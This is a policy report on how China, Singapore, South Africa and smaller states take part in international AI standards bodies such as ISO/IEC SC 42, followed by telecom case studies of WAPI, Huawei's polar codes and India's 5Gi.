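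TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a revised version a year later. The framework separates risks that arise from the technology itself, such as opaque models or poisoned training data, from those that arise from its use, and matches them with technical and organisational measures. It also covers two dangers that most formal standards leave out: loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 revision adds a way of grading risks. Neither version is a standard or legally binding.

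The labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, is binding. Since September 2025, services that generate content for the Chinese public have had to put visible or audible labels on AI-generated text, images, sound and video, and embed information in the file identifying the content as generated and naming the provider. An inspector can check whether a video has a label far more easily than whether a company's risk process is adequate. But the rule addresses deception and does not cover other dangers from AI models.

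GB/T 46347, a standard from October 2025, applies the framework's ideas to company management. It scores an organisation on how well it plans for risks, communicates about them, assesses, treats and monitors them, and reviews the results. The score places the organisation on a scale from "initial" to "optimization". The risks the standard treats as central include discrimination, privacy breaches, deepfakes and "information cocoons", in which recommendation systems show people only what they already like. A high score does not show that any particular model is safe, because it rates the organisation.

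The standard is voluntary, but CESI has announced pilot assessments in software, internet, finance and defence companies. SESEC expects foreign suppliers to large Chinese companies to be asked for an assessment soon, because other voluntary standards in China have become necessary in practice for doing business after similar pilots.

Nine guidance documents on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could follow the same path. They cover subjects such as how agents identify themselves, find each other and use tools, and experts on the project said they might later become voluntary or even mandatory standards. Another document in preparation covers how to evaluate how well large language models are aligned, meaning how far they behave as people intend. It has the clearest connection to AI safety of any document the subcommittee plans, but it would be guidance, so no one would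 have to run the evaluation.

Safety is nevertheless a small part of the subcommittee's work. In April 2026 two of its working groups reviewed ten drafts on chips and computing, seven of them guidance documents because the technology was still changing. One draft, on a common way to program chips from different makers, got an overwhelmingly negative response because many Chinese chip companies could not meet its requirements. Domestic experts evidently do reject some drafts that fit the government's priorities.

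Foreign companies have little part in writing China's national AI standards. Siemens was the only one involved in the first two parts of the 2025 standard on large language models, which set general requirements and test methods. The standard supports China's regulations on generative AI and synthetic media, so foreign providers may have to meet its requirements.

### Borrowing in both directions

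So far, China has taken more from SC 42 on safety than SC 42 has visibly taken from China's national rules. The Chinese subcommittee has adopted the international standards on AI terminology and management systems. GB/T 46347 follows ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's risk management guidance, in describing the risk process, but has its own scoring model. A planned national standard on how far companies have adopted AI, whose main drafters include Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, grew out of an earlier text that refers to ISO/IEC 42001.

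SESEC notes that JTC 21 also draws on ISO/IEC 23894, so a company could use much of the same risk process in both China and the EU. The overlap comes from a shared international source, so it is not evidence that Europe has borrowed from China. SC 42's 2024 resolutions and 2025 plan do not mention TC260's framework or the labelling standard.

Chinese and international guidance on generative AI can differ considerably even when the same people work on both. The main drafters of a proposed Chinese standard on generative AI risks work for Alibaba Cloud and also contribute to SC 42's TS 25568, the project that China leads. They used the structure of TS 25568 for the national draft. But in December 2025 an Alibaba Cloud expert said that its technical content was unlikely to suit China without changes, and that these would be too large for the national standard to count as even a modified adoption.

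Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national version first so that domestic industry would have rules early. If they do, SC 42's other members can compare it with the international version and see which measures the Chinese drafters kept for their own market.

### Counting China's influence

Those who claim that China is capturing AI standards point to its stated aims, the scale of its participation and the ITU cases. Others argue that most of its activity has little effect on what other countries have to do. The SC 42 counts partly support both views.

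| Measure in SC 42 | China | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer posts, September 2025 | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Editorships renewed, October 2024 | 2 | 27 | 7% |
| Editors named for new or possible projects, 2024 | 2 | 18 | 11% |
| Registered experts, 2025 | 106 | more than 800 | up to 13% |
| Published documents led, late 2025 | 6 | 40 | 15% |
| Active projects led, late 2025 | 5 | 61 | 8% |

The shares are approximate because the Chinese figures for experts and projects come from SESEC, while the totals come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. None of the shares is close to giving China control. China's share of published documents is about the same as its share of experts, and its share of posts is smaller.

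A 15% share is far more than the average for a committee of 75 countries. But Cai and Guan note that the United States and China produce most of the world's AI models, so China would expect to write a good part of the standards. Yet Germany and Japan, with smaller AI industries, each had twice as many of the editorships that members renewed in 2024 as China did.

SESEC's list also has far fewer entries than the 29 standards that China's market regulator claims. Even if all 11 projects on the list count, the other 18 must come from elsewhere or from projects that began in 2026. Some of these could be in neighbouring committees. A Chinese expert chairs the JTC 1 subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces, and in November 2025 another became convenor of a new group on neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain (SESEC). Chinese experts also lead the revision of a smart-city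 standard. These roles may be signs of wider Chinese influence in information technology, but they add little evidence of influence on AI safety.

The official counts of posts leave out company ties. China's total would double if it included the post of SC 42's chair, who sits for the United States but works for Huawei. But that assumes the chair acts for Beijing, and the committee's resolutions contain no evidence of that.

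The claim of Chinese capture is strongest for surveillance standards in the ITU, where Chinese organisations have written texts with few or no foreign partners and nobody stopped them. It is weaker for the ITU's facial recognition project, which European governments ended once they paid attention. The American think tank ITIF also treated the ITU as the main concern in its *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023), and urged governments to have the right people follow the work.

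The most significant change in SC 42 would be China's second convenorship, which SESEC reported in December 2025. If the report is right, China now convenes two of the committee's five working groups of its own, as many as Ireland and more than the United States or Japan. China's two groups deal with data and computing, while Ireland convenes the groups responsible for trustworthiness and ISO/IEC 42001 until the end of 2027.

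## Singapore, South Africa and states with few experts

China has 106 registered experts in SC 42, more than most countries could find or pay for. Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, built its own tools for testing AI and then proposed an international standard on the subject. South Africa gained a post through its language specialists. Most other states in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific play little visible part in the drafting, largely because following even one working group takes more time and money than a small standards body can spare.

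### A testing tool before a standard

Singapore's digital agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched AI Verify in May 2022 together with the country's data-protection commission. Companies use its framework of checks and software toolkit to assess their own AI systems. The current version has 106 checks under 11 principles, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. Seventeen concern safety and one concerns explainability.

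For each check, a company follows a process and keeps evidence that it did so. Under transparency, for example, it writes an internal policy on what to tell customers about the system and keeps the document as evidence. This shows that the company has considered the question, but not that customers received clear information. The foundation names 12 organisations that IMDA consulted, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft, so the framework probably reflects some American corporate practice as well as Singaporean policy.

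In mid-2024 the AI Verify Foundation published its *Crosswalk*, which matches each group of controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 with AI Verify checks.

| Controls in ISO/IEC 42001 | Matching AI Verify checks |
|---|---|
| Resources, including data, tools, computing and people | One organisational check |
| Effects on individuals and society | Two safety checks, one on wider well-being |
| Information for users and other parties | Five transparency checks |

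Some of the matches are loose. AI Verify has one check for the standard's five controls on resources, so a company that passes it could still have much to do before an audit.

The mapping shows that Singapore has aligned itself with SC 42, but not that Singapore influenced the standard, ISO/IEC 42001. SC 42's chair, Wael William Diab, welcomed the mapping as a sign that more countries were using the standard.

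Better evidence of outside recognition comes from the United States. In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and IMDA published a joint mapping between AI Verify and NIST's framework for managing AI risks. NIST (2025) published a second one, covering generative AI. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said it would help companies operating in both countries meet their AI safety obligations, the AI Verify Foundation reported. A much larger government found Singapore's framework worth comparing with its own, although American companies don't have to use Singapore's.

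### Singapore's project in SC 42

Singapore has since proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI systems that take text prompts and return text. SC 42's existing standards on AI testing applied to every type of system and gave only high-level guidance. BSI, the British standards body, posted the proposal for public comment as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. The proposal covers benchmarking, which scores a system against criteria set in advance, and red teaming, in which people or other models write hostile prompts to see what harmful behaviour they can provoke.

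The specification leaves out attacks that don't work through prompts, such as poisoning the training data. It also sets no minimum number of prompts, so two testers could follow it, one with a hundred prompts and the other with a hundred thousand, and reach different conclusions about the same chatbot. Still, of the non-Western projects in SC 42, this one probably comes closest to checking whether a model behaves safely.

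The proposal cites two examples of open-source testing tools: Moonshot, which the AI Verify Foundation develops, and Inspect, from the British government's AI institute. It also cites joint tests run by the network of government AI safety institutes, to which Singapore belongs. Singapore could therefore point to working software and completed tests, which most proposers can't do.

The Singaporean agencies announced the project as a "new international standard" on 20 April 2026, in Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). SC 42's members had finished voting on the proposal on 10 June 2025, according to the Serbian standards body's page, ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. The announcement was premature, because in June 2026 ISO still classed the project as an approved work item with a working-group draft. It will be a technical specification,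 not a full standard.

Other countries' experts can still rewrite most of the draft. A joint group with two British co-convenors is responsible for the testing series. In September 2025 that group's roadmap, reproduced by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, still assigned part 8 to a different subject at least five years away. The Singaporean project was therefore probably not in the original plan.

### Hosting and training

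The announcement coincided with SC 42's seventeenth plenary, the first in Southeast Asia, which IMDA and the trade agency Enterprise Singapore hosted from 20 to 24 April 2026. The agencies expected more than 35 national bodies, representing about half of SC 42's member countries, and over 250 experts. The parent committee had also met in Singapore in May 2025 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025).

Singapore used the plenary to train other countries, running a foundational workshop with the American standards body ANSI for members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). ISO held a workshop for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries, the third in a global series. Enterprise Singapore said ISO's workshop focused on the practical application of existing standards, which is useful to regulators but does less to prepare people to write new standards. The agencies' announcement came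 out on opening day, so it includes no results.

Singapore also leads ASEAN's working group on AI governance and its AI work on digital trade standards. If its neighbours adopt the same international texts, Singaporean companies will find it easier to sell to them. That gives Singapore a commercial reason to pay for the training, and it may bring Singapore more influence in the region than it has in Geneva.

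In Singapore, one committee handles AI standards. IMDA lists the committee's co-chairs as Gerry Chng of the consultancy KPMG and Koo Seng Meng of AI Singapore, a national research programme. The committee has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 and written three documents of its own, two of them on security. Singapore is a participating member of SC 42 but held none of the 19 posts in September 2025. So far, its influence depends mainly on one unfinished specification and on other governments' interest in AI Verify.

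### South Africa's post in language processing

Avashlin Moodley of the South African Bureau of Standards (SABS) co-convenes a joint group on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. ISO lists the group under both SC 42 and ISO/TC 37, ISO's committee on language and terminology, and Moodley represents TC 37. South Africa could therefore gain a post in AI through a field in which it already had specialists.

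South Africa has 12 official languages, and its institutions were familiar with ISO/TC 37 long before the group existed. *An introduction of ISO/TC37* (Janke, Bosch and Calteaux, 2017) presented the committee's work to South African researchers, including standards that SABS had adopted. Janke, Bosch and Calteaux worked for the government's arts and culture department, the University of South Africa and the national research council.

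SC 42 and ISO/TC 37 set up the joint group in April 2024. It had published nothing by mid-2026.

| Text | Content | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Methods for evaluating language systems | Public enquiry, autumn 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 23281 | Overview of language tasks | Committee draft, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 26320 | Building and maintaining text collections | Begun April 2026 |
| Study item 25526 | Classification of language-processing methods | American editor named in 2024 |

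ISO/IEC 23282 is the most important of the four because it will contain requirements. It is also a draft European standard, according to the German standards body's catalogue (DIN, 2026). If the European Commission later cites it, a text from a group that a South African helps to run could gain legal effect in the EU.

However, there is little sign that South Africans wrote it. Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI 23282* dates the project to October 2023, six months before the group existed. SC 42's 2024 resolutions name no South African editor for any project.

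South African influence is more likely in the overview of language tasks. ISO describes the overview as covering all languages and dialects, "whether official or not", and how linguistic diversity affects each task. This matters for safety because a system that refuses dangerous requests in English may not refuse them in isiZulu. But experts from France, India or many other countries could have asked for the same breadth, and the group's working papers are not public. The overview is a technical report, so it will not require anyone to test a system in a second language.

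### What keeps other states out

A national standards body needs specialists before it can send any abroad. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers leave their home countries. Companies in richer countries offer better salaries and equipment, and the strongest degree programmes are mostly in the United States and Britain. By July 2025, 13 African countries had an AI strategy or a draft policy, and officials may well turn to the few specialists who stay for both this work and international standards.

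Larger countries can divide the work much more finely. Germany has a national committee just for the joint language group, while Singapore has one committee for all of AI. A smaller standards body may have one official for all of information technology, from bank cards to data centres.

Attendance at the parent committee shows how hard it is for states with few experts to participate regularly. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) listed Ecuador, Lebanon and Zimbabwe among the P-members for its November 2025 meeting in Chengdu, and Tanzania as an observer. None of the four was on its list for São Paulo six months later. Nigeria and South Africa were the only African countries on both lists, and neither list included a Caribbean or Pacific island state. A single absence does not mean that a country has withdrawn, but the other members may settle questions that its delegates wanted to discuss.

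Language is a further obstacle. SC 42 writes and debates its drafts in English, and small differences in wording, such as "shall" instead of "should", decide whether a sentence is a requirement. The ITU works in six languages, and a group of member states chaired by Rebecca Mukite of Uganda oversees this, according to ITU's *Summary Record of the Seventeenth Meeting*. Germany reduces the problem for its own companies by publishing the draft on evaluating language systems in German as well as English. A country whose officials work in Portuguese or Swahili would need to pay for its own translation.

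Documents also cost money. DIN charges from €229.30 for that one draft. Even well-funded communities object to such prices. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 22 Business Plan 2025* (2025) says newer programming languages are difficult to attract because their developers prefer to work in the open, while the ISO and IEC business model rules out free publication. ISO also charges its national members an annual fee based on the size of their economies, and cheaper classes of membership carry fewer rights to take part.

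States that stay away lose the chance to raise their own concerns. According to Okolo and Raji, the African Union's 2024 AI strategy has categories for environmental, system-level and structural risks, and for risks to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge. SC 42 has published a report on the environmental effects of AI, edited by an Australian, but its published list of new work contains nothing on indigenous knowledge.

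### A year in one working group

No public source gives the full cost of taking part, but we can roughly estimate it for one African specialist who follows the joint language group. The length and frequency of plenaries and the price of the draft come from Enterprise Singapore and DIN. The other figures are assumptions: a return fare of €1,500, six hotel nights at €200 each, a two-hour call every fortnight with two hours of preparation for each, and three days of work on each of the group's four texts.

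| Item | Working days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two five-day plenary weeks | 10 | – |
| Travel to both | 4 | €5,400 |
| 24 online calls, with preparation | 12 | – |
| Reading and commenting on four texts | 12 | – |
| One copy of a draft for a colleague outside the committee | – | €229 |
| **Total** | **38** | **€5,629** |

The time comes to about a sixth of a working year, not counting any meetings at home to agree the country's position. Work on the evaluation standard began three years ago, and it is still a draft. Over those three years, the total would be 114 days and nearly €17,000.

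Joining online would save almost all the money but only four of the 38 days. Travel grants and video links therefore address the smaller part of the problem, at least where an employer has to give up a scarce specialist. Following all 11 of SC 42's working groups at the same rate would take more than one full-time person.

European specialists can sometimes get paid for standards work through an EU-funded programme. StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC DIS 23282* lists one of the programme's fellows, who is working on the same evaluation standard. A similar grant for an African or Caribbean specialist would probably do more than another training workshop, because it would pay for their time in the months between meetings.

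### What the remedies have achieved

ISO's efforts have done more to bring developing countries into SC 42 than to involve them in drafting. Developing countries make up a third of the committee's members, but none of the editors it named or reappointed in October 2024 came from Africa or Latin America. Besides the workshops, ISO has held an online roundtable for the heads of African standards bodies. SABS's *African NSBs convene at virtual ISO roundtable* presented it as an opportunity for the region's trade and industry. Such events can help a standards body make the case for funding at home, but they don't provide it. In 2025, SC 42 did not know whether ISO, IEC or both would go on producing its own AI workshops.

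Hybrid meetings are more useful to a small delegation, but time zones limit them. During the Singapore plenary, a nine-to-five session ran from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. in Lima. In its *Appreciation of all participants* (2025), another ISO committee, TC 154, formally thanked members for taking part "during unearthly hours".

The United Nations has supported a different remedy, a shared catalogue of standards. The ITU, ISO and IEC launched the AI Standards Exchange Database in Geneva in July 2025, in response to the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact. It lets users search more than 700 AI standards and reports, including drafts, in one place (Digital Watch, *High-level AI Standards panel*, 2025). The first contributors also included the IEEE and the IETF (ITU, *AI Standards for Global Impact*, 2025). *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) refers to a dataset of more than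 1,400 AI and related standards, so the database may cover only about half the field.

An official with no budget can use it to find out quickly what exists before writing a new rule. But ISO and IEC still sell most of their standards, and finding a draft does not give anyone a say in it. The organisers planned to add training in 2026.

At the launch, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that the usual development cycle for standards was "not fit for purpose" for AI and called for faster work. Faster work could hurt the countries the database is meant to help. Shortening the comment period on committee drafts is an obvious way to save time, but small national bodies need that time to find a specialist. Faveri and colleagues recommend both speed and wider participation, but their five-phase plan for standards bodies puts acceleration second and participation last.

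At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called for those countries to take a substantive part in setting AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation methods. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) also called for "interoperability, not uniformity", with room for national rules. These two aims can conflict. A country that adopts an ISO/IEC standard unchanged, as India and Singapore have done with ISO/IEC 42001, gains compatibility but loses room for its own rules.

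Before the meeting, the South Centre had said in its *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that participation is so low because countries with limited resources cannot follow the many forums that now discuss AI. It asked for help with travel to Geneva and New York, online access and regional consultations. It also wanted governments to remain the main actors in AI governance, which is not how SC 42's working groups operate.

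The dialogue cannot change the rules of ISO or IEC, which are outside the UN, but its member states could pay for experts. The South Centre asked for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes". Meeting that request for standards would require ISO and IEC to publish how many experts each country has in each working group and how many of that country's comments the drafters accept.

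## Telecom standards: three attempts by China and India

Non-Western states and companies have been trying to shape telecom standards for much longer than AI standards, and three of their attempts had very different outcomes. In 2006 the members of ISO and IEC voted down WAPI, China's security system for wireless networks. Ten years later 3GPP, where companies vote instead of countries, accepted a Huawei-backed method of correcting transmission errors, which every 5G phone now uses. India wrote 5Gi, its own version of 5G for villages, but gave it up in 2022 in return for two changes to the common standard.

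### WAPI, a Chinese standard for Wi-Fi

Early Wi-Fi networks were easy to break into because their protection relied on a weak 40-bit key that every user of a network shared. The IEEE was working on a much stronger amendment, 802.11i. In August 2001, long before it was ready, China's information ministry set up a 26-member group, including Huawei, Lenovo and the computer maker Founder, to write a Chinese alternative. *WAPI* (Gao, 2008) reconstructs what happened next using documents and interviews with seven experts, some of them from the ministry and Huawei.

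Under WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure), a central server checks the identity of both the user's device and the access point, and a cipher then encrypts the traffic between them. Gao considers this more advanced than any of Wi-Fi's schemes, including 802.11i, because those use symmetric cryptography, in which both sides hold the same secret key. But WAPI's cipher is symmetric too, so any advantage had to lie in how users prove their identity. In *China's WAPI Policy*, Cromer (2005) found it unclear whether WAPI was more secure. Outsiders could not check because the Chinese government treated the cipher as a state secret.

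In November 2003 the Chinese government banned the production, import and sale of any wireless-network equipment that did not comply with WAPI, starting that December. It gave the cipher to only 11 Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers had to license it through a manufacturing agreement with one of the 11, many of which were their competitors. Cromer counts about two dozen companies, so the list may have grown.

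Officials then gave foreign companies until June 2004 to comply, and the companies used the time to organise. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, threatened that its members would stop shipping wireless equipment to China. Broadcom, the largest maker of Wi-Fi chips, feared that it would have to disclose its designs to Chinese competitors. Intel announced in April that it had no plans to sell chips that supported WAPI, and a Chinese ministry official confirmed that the requested royalties had been too high for the company. The American commerce secretary, secretary of state and trade representative wrote jointly to two Chinese vice-premiers.

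Chinese manufacturers were not ready either. Only Founder had gotten WAPI products certified by April, and two ministry officials said its access points were incompatible with existing Wi-Fi and too expensive to produce. If the ban had taken effect in June, China would have shut out foreign equipment without a ready replacement.

At trade talks on 21 April 2004, China agreed to suspend the mandate indefinitely. In return, the United States promised to ease some restrictions on high-tech exports and to support China's bid for market-economy status at the WTO. WAPI therefore had some value as a bargaining chip. *The Rise of China in Technology Standards*, a report for the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, calls China's separate standards an effective trade tool, particularly for lowering the royalties Chinese firms pay. Intel's refusal suggests that the tactic works only when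 a foreign company needs the Chinese market more than it fears the terms.

### The 2006 ballot

China applied in July 2004 to have ISO and IEC adopt WAPI. The United States refused visas to three of the five Chinese representatives for a meeting in Orlando that November. The following February, the organisers of a meeting in Frankfurt removed WAPI from the agenda on procedural grounds, and the Chinese delegation walked out.

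ISO and IEC eventually put WAPI and 802.11i to a vote at the same time, as rival amendments to the international standard for wireless networks. Both took the fast track, in which a finished text skips the working group and goes straight to a ballot. Voting on the WAPI draft, ISO/IEC's *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (2005), lasted from 7 October 2005 to 7 March 2006.

Countries could in principle approve both amendments, but the IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *Fast Track Executive Summary Letter* (2006) argued that no single version of the standard could contain both without contradicting itself. IEEE 802 (2005) also objected that the Chinese text left out the cipher, so nobody could build a compatible product from it. China released the cipher in January 2006, when only two months of voting remained.

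| | WAPI | 802.11i |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 30 | 31 |
| Votes in favour | 8 (27%) | 24 (77%) |
| Share in favour, as the press reported it | 22% | 86% |
| Result | Rejected | Approved |

The vote counts come from Gao, and the press figures come from documents that InformationWeek reported on. The two sets probably differ because ISO and IEC tally the votes of the committee's participating members separately from the total vote. WAPI was far below the two-thirds it needed on either count.

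In comments explaining their votes, some members objected that China had developed WAPI in a relatively closed process and had not disclosed parts of the technology, and that WAPI seemed incompatible with existing Wi-Fi. According to Gao, members also worried that a secret cipher could hide a back door. New Zealand thought parts of WAPI could be valuable additions to the standard later.

According to Grimes (2006), in *More WiFi*, China accused the IEEE of dirty tricks and appealed twice, and its standards group claimed to have 49 pieces of evidence that the IEEE had broken ISO's rules. Some members did complain of intense lobbying, and the refused visas were a fair grievance. But WAPI would have needed 12 more votes out of 30, and a country could easily reject a security standard with a secret cipher without prompting from the IEEE.

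China could also have accepted a compromise. The IEEE offered in November 2003 to build WAPI into 802.11i, and around the time of the ballot it again offered to harmonise the two. Experts from both sides met in Beijing in August 2005 but could not agree, and the Chinese group later complained that the IEEE had been condescending. The Chinese delegation walked out again at the June 2006 meeting to review the ballot. ISO published 802.11i the next month, which made a compulsory WAPI harder to defend at the WTO.

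By then the market had largely settled on 802.11i. The IEEE counted more than 200 million devices that could run it, with 275,000 new Wi-Fi devices added every day. A laptop that supported only WAPI could not have connected to Wi-Fi in most of the world's airports and cafés. Before the result, an unnamed Chinese standards official had said that it would not change WAPI's wide use in China, according to *ISO Says “No” to WAPI, China is Not Amused*. The government told public bodies to give priority to Chinese wireless technology, and from 2009 it required phones with Wi-Fi to support WAPI as well. Manufacturers complied, but people rarely use WAPI.

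China tried ISO and IEC again in 2009. Kenya, South Korea, Switzerland and the Czech Republic voted for the new project and promised to take part, but the Kenyans and Czechs did not join the discussion of comments afterwards. China withdrew the proposal in 2011.

### Polar codes and 5G

Kennedy and Suttmeier (2008) noted in *Standards, Stakeholders, and Innovation* that China was becoming more involved in international standards organisations after WAPI. Huawei's work on error correction for 5G shows how much a company could gain in these organisations.

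Radio links corrupt some bits, so a transmitter adds extra bits that the receiver uses to find and correct errors. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that every channel has a maximum rate for reliable transmission. Engineers want an error-correcting code that gets close to this limit without requiring too much computation on a phone.

Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes add bits that each record whether a small group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If a group doesn't match its record, the receiver detects an error and can find the wrong bit by comparing overlapping groups. A chip can run many of these checks at once, so LDPC codes suit large, fast downloads.

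Polar codes combine the bits before sending them so that some positions become almost perfectly reliable and others almost useless. The transmitter puts the message in the reliable positions and fills the rest with values the receiver already knows. The receiver then decodes the positions one after another. This is slow for long blocks, but polar codes perform very well on short ones. Huawei and its allies calculated that polar codes beat LDPC by up to one decibel on blocks of 80 to 1,000 bits, which means they can match its reliability with up to about a fifth less transmitting power.

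A Turkish professor, Erdal Arıkan, published the first paper on polar codes in 2008. According to Clarke's *Huawei honours Turkish professor for 5G polar codes*, Huawei saw their potential in 2010 and spent years developing them. Huawei (2016) announced successful field trials just before the decisive meetings, following earlier tests under a Chinese group that promotes 5G. The company also had a commercial reason to prefer a new technology, because the basic patents on LDPC codes, which date from the 1960s, had expired, while anyone who worked on polar codes early could still patent a good deal.

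### Three meetings in 2016

3GPP's radio group chose the codes at three meetings in the second half of 2016. A proposal needs more than 71% of the votes, according to Lenovo's vice-president Huang Ying, whose account appears in China Policy's *global 5G standards*. Subsidiaries can join 3GPP as separate members. Huawei's supporters included its subsidiaries HiSilicon, a chip company, and Neul, a British firm, while Nokia's included its Shanghai affiliate.

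In Gothenburg in August, LDPC had the widest support. Qualcomm, Samsung, Nokia and Intel backed it, but so did the Chinese companies ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, and India's Reliance Jio. China Mobile and China Unicom sided with Huawei, as did the European operators Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telecom Italia. Ericsson and LG wanted to keep the turbo codes that 4G uses, at least for some purposes.

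The argument sharpened in Lisbon in October, when Ericsson, Orange, LG, NEC, Sony and others warned in a joint 3GPP proposal, *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), that polar codes carried "significant risk". Nobody had yet built a commercial product with them, and some members doubted that a decoder could be small and efficient enough. By then ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo had joined a proposal to use LDPC for long blocks and polar codes for short ones. Only Huawei voted for polar codes alone, TechNode (2018) reported. The group chose LDPC for long blocks of data.

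In November the members settled the rest, choosing LDPC for the whole data channel and Polar codes for the control channel. The data channel carries videos, web pages and other user data, while the control channel carries short instructions on when and where a phone can find that data.

Huawei received the smaller share by traffic. But a phone must read its instructions before it can receive anything on the data channel, so every manufacturer had to build both codes. Qualcomm, LDPC's main backer, was soon adding polar coding to its own 5G prototype (Qualcomm, 2017). *Design of Polar Codes in 5G New Radio* (2018) describes 5G as the first standard to use polar codes, ten years after their invention.

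In May 2018, internet users in China discovered that Lenovo had supported LDPC in 2016 and questioned its loyalty. Huang answered that 3GPP's debates are mainly technical and concern companies' interests, not countries', and pointed out that many other Chinese firms had supported LDPC too. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, gave a slightly different account in a public letter, writing that in the November round Lenovo had considered "the country's overall industrial cooperation" and chosen polar codes, although it had done little technical work on them.

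Liu was writing under pressure to look patriotic, so the letter may exaggerate the national motive. Still, between August and October several Chinese companies went from supporting LDPC alone to supporting the compromise that included polar codes. The voting record cannot show whether they did so out of national loyalty, because Huawei persuaded them, or because a compromise looked like the quickest way to a decision.

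### Patents and royalties

A patent is standard-essential if nobody can follow the standard without using the invention. Owners of such patents normally promise to license them on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, but a company whose patented method goes into the standard can still collect royalties from competitors or trade its patents for access to theirs. This is a large part of why telecom companies send engineers to standards meetings for years.

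ABI Research, a market-research firm, found that patents on LDPC codes are spread across many companies. Samsung held the most but did not dominate, and Huawei was among the other large holders. The count came from a simple Google Patents search, which does not show whether a patent is essential to 5G. Polar patents are newer and still in force, so since the November decision, every 5G phone maker has had to license them.

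UC San Diego, like Huawei, holds a patent on polar coding. It covers work by the university's researchers Ido Tal and Alexander Vardy, and Samsung has licensed it. Manufacturers tend to license a company's whole set of 5G patents together, so polar codes have no separate price. The decision probably earned Huawei more by strengthening its position in licensing negotiations than through any identifiable fee.

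The advantage may last for another generation. According to 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026), the 6G study takes LDPC and polar codes as its starting point. A moderator from ZTE, which at first backed only LDPC, wrote the summary.

### 5Gi, for villages far from a tower

India's main concern was coverage. A tower can transmit much more strongly than a phone, so the size of a rural cell often depends on how far the phone's signal carries. The phone's amplifier has to leave room for the signal's highest peaks, so the phone has to send a signal with high peaks at a lower average power, and it doesn't reach as far.

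The 5G standard already included pi/2-BPSK, a simple, slow type of signal with low peaks. India's telecom standards society, TSDSI, added filtering that lowers the peaks further, so a phone can transmit at higher power and reach a more distant tower. TSDSI called the approach Low Mobility Large Cell because it is meant for large cells whose users move slowly. *All about Indias own 5G called 5Gi*, from the government's telecom training institute, NTIPRIT, presents it as a way to cover remote areas with fewer towers, filling a gap in 3GPP's technology.

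TSDSI is an industry-led non-profit and one of the regional organisations that own 3GPP, so it had a route into the common standard. It also took its version to the ITU, which decides what counts as 5G. In July 2019 TSDSI submitted one of five candidate technologies, according to IEEE ComSoc's *India’s TSDSI candidate IMT 2020 RIT with Low Mobility Large Cell (LMLC)* (2019). The ITU recognised TSDSI's technology, 5Gi, in 2021, giving India an approved 5G standard of its own. The telecom ministry's Telecommunication Engineering Centre began consulting on whether to adopt it nationally.

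Indian operators opposed 5Gi. In several letters to the telecom ministry, summarised by Joy (2021), the Cellular Operators Association of India argued that 5Gi would burden operators and that compulsory use could raise phone prices, because manufacturers would need a different chip. GSA, the equipment manufacturers' association, had also held talks with the ministry about the benefits of a single worldwide standard. GSA's members had an interest in selling the same equipment everywhere, but the cost argument is sound. The design costs of a chip made for one country are spread over fewer phones, and the rural users 5Gi was meant to serve are among those least able to pay more.

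In December 2021, TSDSI and 3GPP agreed to merge their specifications. 3GPP would make two changes to Release 17, the next version of its specifications, to clarify how pi/2-BPSK works. In return, TSDSI promised to use the merged specifications in India and to stop updating 5Gi at the ITU (3GPP, 2021). Onsitego reported that TSDSI then asked the Telecommunication Engineering Centre to abandon national adoption of 5Gi. 3GPP approved the changes in March 2022.

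TSDSI (2022) described the merger as the culmination of work its members had begun in 2016. India did get its most important idea into a standard used worldwide. However, the two changes deal only with pi/2-BPSK, while an ITU evaluation document also covers other Indian improvements, such as reducing control-signal overhead. India also gave up the right to develop its own version further.

India's 5G networks launched later in 2022, with equipment that almost certainly predated Release 17. By the end of 2025 the country had nearly 400 million 5G subscriptions, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenSignal*, out of about 1.17 billion mobile subscribers. Cheap, standard phones drove much of that growth, as the operators had predicted. The number of rural cells that now use the Indian waveform is unknown.

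### Why two of the three got something

| | WAPI | Polar codes | 5Gi |
|---|---|---|---|
| From start of work to final decision | 2001–2006 | 2010–2016 | 2016–2022 |
| Who decided | National bodies in ISO and IEC | Companies in 3GPP | The ITU, then companies in 3GPP |
| Text in the international standard | None | Coding for the control channel | Two changes to one type of signal |
| Use | In Chinese phones, but rarely active | Every 5G phone and network | Unknown |

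All three attempts took five or six years, so patience alone doesn't explain the results. China's WAPI group spent its first two years working without the foreign companies that owned most of the existing technology, then tried to force its standard on them. Before the decision, Huawei and TSDSI argued their cases inside 3GPP, where other engineers could test their claims and ask for changes.

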